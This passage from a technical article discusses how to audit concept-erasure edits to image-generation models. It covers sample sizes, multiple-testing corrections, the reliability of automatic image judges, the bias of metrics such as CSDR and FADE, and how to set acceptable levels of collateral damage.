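Controls matter because damage isn't always worst near the target. George and colleagues erased Pikachu by training only for a high reward, and the edited model drew 61 percent of related concepts correctly but only 33 percent of general ones. An audit limited to related concepts would have missed the larger loss.

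Besides sharing seeds between the two models, an evaluator should compare the base model with itself, using two different sets of seeds, to learn what a measure shows when nothing has changed. One of the measures that Liu and colleagues propose illustrates why. It compares the CLIP similarity $S$ of $N$ base-model images $x_i$ with that of $N$ edited-model images $y_j$:

$$\mathrm{CSDR}=\frac{100}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|S(x_i)-S(y_j)|}{S(x_i)}$$

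The absolute value prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes CSDR positive even when both batches come from the same model. If similarities average 30 and typically vary by 3 points, an edit that changed nothing would still produce a CSDR of about 11 percent.

The fourth step shows differences in damage that an average can hide. In the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, EAP and Receler both lowered the compositional mean by 6.7 percent. But EAP lowered the score for three-dimensional position by 15.2 percent and the score for colour by 8.8 percent, while Receler lowered position by 5.6 percent and colour by 18.9 percent.

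The lowest of many noisy figures is low partly by chance, so the worst result should be interpreted with care. If a model retains each of 100 concepts at a true rate of 90 percent, and an evaluator generates 200 images per concept, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 85 percent. One solution is to identify the worst concept with half of the images and measure its retention with the other half.

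### How many images an audit needs

Suppose the base model draws a concept correctly in 90 percent of images and the edited model in 80 percent. An evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this fall with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The approximate number of independent images needed from each model is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.16)}{0.01}\approx196$$

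The value 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The audit needs about 200 images per model for each concept, and smaller samples can detect only larger losses.

| Images per model | Retention after the edit that the audit would probably detect, starting from 90% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 59% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 160 | 79% |
| 200 | 80% |
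| 500 | 84% |

HUB used 10 images per word, Wei and colleagues 30 per prompt, Wang and colleagues 50 per concept, and George and colleagues 160. Their averages over many concepts are much more precise than their results for single concepts.

Shared seeds can reduce the required number of image pairs, because an evaluator can count the pairs in which only one image is correct. About 76 pairs are enough if the edit ruins some correct images and never repairs a wrong one, but the evaluator still needs about 200 if the two images in a pair succeed or fail independently.

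Generating several images from one prompt provides less information than using a new prompt for each image, because images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. George and colleagues generated eight images for each of 20 prompts. If the correlation between images from the same prompt is 0.1, each model's 160 images provide about as much information as 94 independent ones. Using the same prompts for both models recovers some of the lost information.

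Auditing 100 concepts with 200 images per concept from each of the two models requires 40,000 images. Wei and colleagues took 2.5 seconds to generate an image with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one professional graphics card. Edited models took 4 to 20 seconds per image, partly because of inefficient code. At these speeds, the base model's 20,000 images would take 14 hours and the edited model's one to five days. The evaluator can reuse the base model's images for every later edit. This workload is modest by the field's standards, since the larger version of the COCO protocol requires 30,000 images per model.

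### Testing many concepts at once

An audit of 100 concepts involves 100 significance tests. Even if the edit had no effect, about five of them would be significant at the 5 percent level, and about half of those would look like losses. An evaluator who reported only the significant losses could make a harmless edit look damaging.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests. The test for each concept then has to reach the 0.05 percent level, which requires about 470 images per model instead of 200, or 94,000 images in total.

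The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged concepts to 5 percent. The evaluator sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\times k/100$, and flags the first $k$ concepts. If the edit affected about 20 concepts, the cut-off is near 1 percent, and about 300 images per model are enough.

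A third option is to test in two rounds. The evaluator first screens all 100 concepts with 200 images per concept from each model, then retests those that show a significant loss with 400 new images per concept from each model. An unaffected concept has about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant loss in each round, so the expected number of false alarms after both rounds is $100\times0.025^2\approx0.06$. A real fall from 90 to 80 percent has a 78 percent chance of being significant in both rounds. If 20 concepts reach the second round, it adds 16,000 images.

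### Who judges the images

Inspecting 40,000 images by hand is impractical, so audits rely on automatic judges. Liu and colleagues tested several common ones on real photographs and on images from Stable Diffusion.

They first checked whether the CLIP score can be used to detect target content that remains in an image. They generated images from prompts with and without the target words and scored each image against both versions of the prompt. For nudity and Van Gogh's style, the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could reliably separate images with the target from those without it.

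They then tested NudeNet, along with Q16, which labels images as safe or harmful, and ResNet-50, which recognises objects. They also used CLIP to choose between two labels, such as "nude" and "properly dressed". They propose MultClf, which keeps CLIP's image network fixed and adds a small trained classifier for each target. Its training data combines photographs with images from Stable Diffusion.

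The table gives the results for generated images. The last column can be calculated from the published precision and recall because half of the test images were meant to show the target.

| Target | Judge | Target images recognised | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | NudeNet | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Nudity | Q16 | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Nudity | CLIP, two labels | 99.4% | 43.5% |
| Nudity | MultClf | 99.0% | 0.7% |
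| Church | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0% |
| Church | CLIP, two labels | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Church | MultClf | 99.4% | 1.2% |
| Van Gogh | CLIP, two labels | 78.8% | 4.7% |
| Van Gogh | MultClf | 99.0% | 1.5% |

When used to detect nudity, NudeNet misses over 40 percent of the target images, while CLIP wrongly flags over 40 percent of the others. The same edit could therefore look thorough when evaluated with NudeNet and ineffective when evaluated with CLIP.

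A classifier for artists' styles did well on the kind of paintings in its training data but missed many Van Gogh images from other sources, including generated ones. EMMA's style classifier comes from the same project, so errors by the classifier may partly explain its low success rate on the base model's images.

MultClf's figures probably overstate how well it would work in an audit. Each generated image takes its label from its prompt, so if Stable Diffusion draws a clothed person for a nude prompt, a judge that correctly detects no nudity is marked wrong. MultClf was trained on images labelled the same way and may have learned other features of the images those prompts produce. The generated images in its training and test sets also came only from the unedited model. It covers four targets, and each new one requires thousands of training images. An audit of retention would also need classifiers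 for all the neighbours.

An automated judge that is accurate on images from the base model can be much less accurate on images from an edited one. In the hand-labelled test by Wei and colleagues, the object classifier they adopted became less accurate after an edit, and the two alternatives did even worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, CLIP fell from 0.97 to an average of 0.51, and ShareGPT4V, an image-captioning model, fell from 1.00 to 0.37.

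The effect on an audit depends on whether the errors change. Let $t$ be the true retention, $r$ the share of correct images that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong images that it accepts. The measured retention is then:

$$m=rt+f(1-t)$$

If $r=0.76$ and $f=0$ for both models, a fall in true retention from 90 to 80 percent appears as a fall from 68 to 61 percent. The fall is still detectable, but the evaluator needs about 620 images per model instead of 200. If $r$ differs between the models, the judge's scores can show damage that never happened. For example, if true retention is 90 percent in both models but $r$ drops from 0.97 to 0.87, retention appears to fall from 87 to 78 percent. With a hand-labelled sample from each model, the evaluator can estimate that model's $r$ and $f$ and correct for them.

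### CLIP as a classifier and CLIP as a score

Several audits use CLIP to classify images. Doubts about the CLIP score don't necessarily apply to this use, because a classifier depends only on which label in a fixed list is most similar to the image, while the score depends on how large the similarity is.

Suppose an image of a donkey has a similarity of 0.29 to "donkey" and 0.24 to "horse". After an edit, the same prompt and seed produce an image that scores 0.26 for "donkey" and 0.28 for "horse". The similarity to the prompt falls by only 0.03, which an average over thousands of captions would hide. But the classifier's label changes from "donkey" to "horse", so the audit counts the image as a failure.

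The classifier can also miss damage that lowers the similarity more. A badly distorted donkey's similarity to the prompt "donkey" might fall by 0.07 to 0.22, but the classifier would still label it a donkey if it scored only 0.19 for "horse".

The list of labels also affects the result. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, CLIP had to tell churches from birds, which is much easier than telling churches from castles. Wang and colleagues made the task harder by including the targets' close relatives among their 65 labels. If a list contains "donkey" but no similar animals, CLIP will label almost any four-legged animal with long ears a donkey.

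Models that answer questions about images do not need a fixed list. George and colleagues asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, a yes-or-no question about each image. They trained their edit with a CLIP-based measure, so judging the images with a different model also makes it less likely that training fitted the edit to the weaknesses of the model that judges it. Amara and colleagues combined CLIP labels, questions, a defect model and human raters. Using several measures takes more work, but they have different weaknesses.

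### Separate figures for related and general concepts

George and colleagues report the share of images without the target, retention of related concepts, and retention of general concepts. Reporting the two retention figures separately takes little space and shows where the damage lies. After erasing Van Gogh, for example, they test Impressionism as a related concept. They generate about 10,000 images per edited model, covering about 60 concepts.

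The table shows six methods, averaged over the removal of three styles (cartoon, Van Gogh and Monet).

| Method | Target absent | Related concepts retained | General concepts retained | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 32% | 85% | 88% | 6.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 86% | 72% | 87% | 7.3 |
| DUO | 56% | 49% | 87% | 9.0 |
| ESD-x | 70% | 71% | 82% | 9.5 |
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% | 9.6 |
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% | 14.8 |

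Concept Ablation, DUO and UCE retained the same share of general concepts, but the share of related concepts they retained ranged from 49 to 93 percent. A single retention figure would have hidden this difference. The first column is also necessary, because EraseDiff and UCE left the target in most images.

The full comparison includes 11 methods, two of which collapsed, with FIDs above 170. Among the other nine, better FID has a rank correlation of 0.78 with general retention and 0.28 with related retention. Nine methods are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect this pattern because FID gives little weight to any one concept's neighbours.

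The paper gives only one overall accuracy for the base model, 89 percent, so a reader can't tell whether the base model drew related and general concepts equally well. Dividing each figure by the base model's corresponding rate, as Wang and colleagues do, would solve this. An average over related concepts can also change little when the model loses one of them, so the worst concept should have its own column.

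### Damage that nobody thought to test

An audit finds only the kinds of damage it measures, and few people would think of checking bananas after erasing Pikachu.

Benitez Pereira and colleagues partly address this problem by testing every member of a group after each erasure. But the number of images needed grows with the square of the group's size. With 200 images per test instead of their four, testing one method on 100 entities would require two million images. Their approach also can't reveal harm outside the chosen group.

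Another option is to compare two models' output as a whole, as George and colleagues do with FADE:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid y)}{p_u(x\mid y)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid y)}{p_r(x\mid y)}\right]$$

Here $p_r(x\mid y)$ is the probability that a model retrained without the unwanted data assigns to image $x$ for prompt $y$, and $p_u(x\mid y)$ is the corresponding probability for the edited model. FADE is zero only if the two models behave identically on those prompts. It can be computed without a list of suspected damage. However, it requires the retrained model and doesn't identify what changed.

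FADE can also give a misleading ranking. In the tests on styles, Scissorhands had a FADE of 150, the third best of the 11 methods, although it retained only 17 percent of related concepts and 30 percent of general ones. Its FID of 171.3 clearly indicated this collapse. The paper averages FADE only over the styles with available scores, so missing results may partly explain the discrepancy.

A search over a large vocabulary could point to specific damage. Bui and colleagues' erasure method does something similar during training, searching for the concepts most sensitive to the edit so it can protect them. An evaluator could generate four images for each of 3,000 common words with the original and edited models, using shared seeds, and rank the words by their average drop in CLIP similarity. This would take 12,000 images per model. The evaluator could then test the 50 worst words with 200 new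 images each.

Such a screen would find only large losses. If the drop for a single pair of images has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of four pairs has a standard error of 1.5. A drop of 12.4 points, like that of the indoor basketball court, would stand out, but about 70 of the 3,000 words would show a drop of at least 3 points by chance. The screen could also miss distorted limbs or a shift from depicting women to depicting men, and one-word prompts wouldn't reveal compositional failures.

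### Training for the audit, and where to set the bar

Once an audit becomes standard, developers can train their edits to pass it. When George and colleagues added prompts for related concepts while erasing Pikachu, retention of related concepts rose from 76 to 84 percent. This is a real benefit if it extends to related concepts outside the training prompts; otherwise, the audit overstates how much the model has kept. Prompts for general concepts raised related retention almost as much, to 82 percent, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to the concepts used in training.

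A secret test set would make such training harder. Benitez Pereira and colleagues describe an established format for machine-learning competitions in which competitors receive public training data and a referee scores their entries on data they have never seen. For safety edits, the referee could publish the neighbour categories and scoring rules but keep the concepts and prompts secret, replacing them from time to time.

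There is also no agreed level of acceptable damage. Wang and colleagues point out that none of their 13 methods both removed more than 90 percent of the target and kept more than 80 percent of the neighbours. TRUST would pass if the second threshold were 75 percent, but if both were 80 percent, it would fail and UCE, ESD and SEOT would pass. The right balance depends on the use, since a developer removing sexual images of children has good reason to accept more collateral damage than one removing a brand's logo.

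A significance test can't replace such a decision, because a small audit may find no significant loss for lack of data. A developer who wants to claim that an edit is harmless should first set a limit, such as a loss of 5 percentage points, and then show that the loss is very likely smaller. If a concept's true retention is 90 percent both before and after the edit, the developer needs about 565 independent images from each model to have an 80 percent chance of showing this. That is nearly three times as many as it takes to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent.
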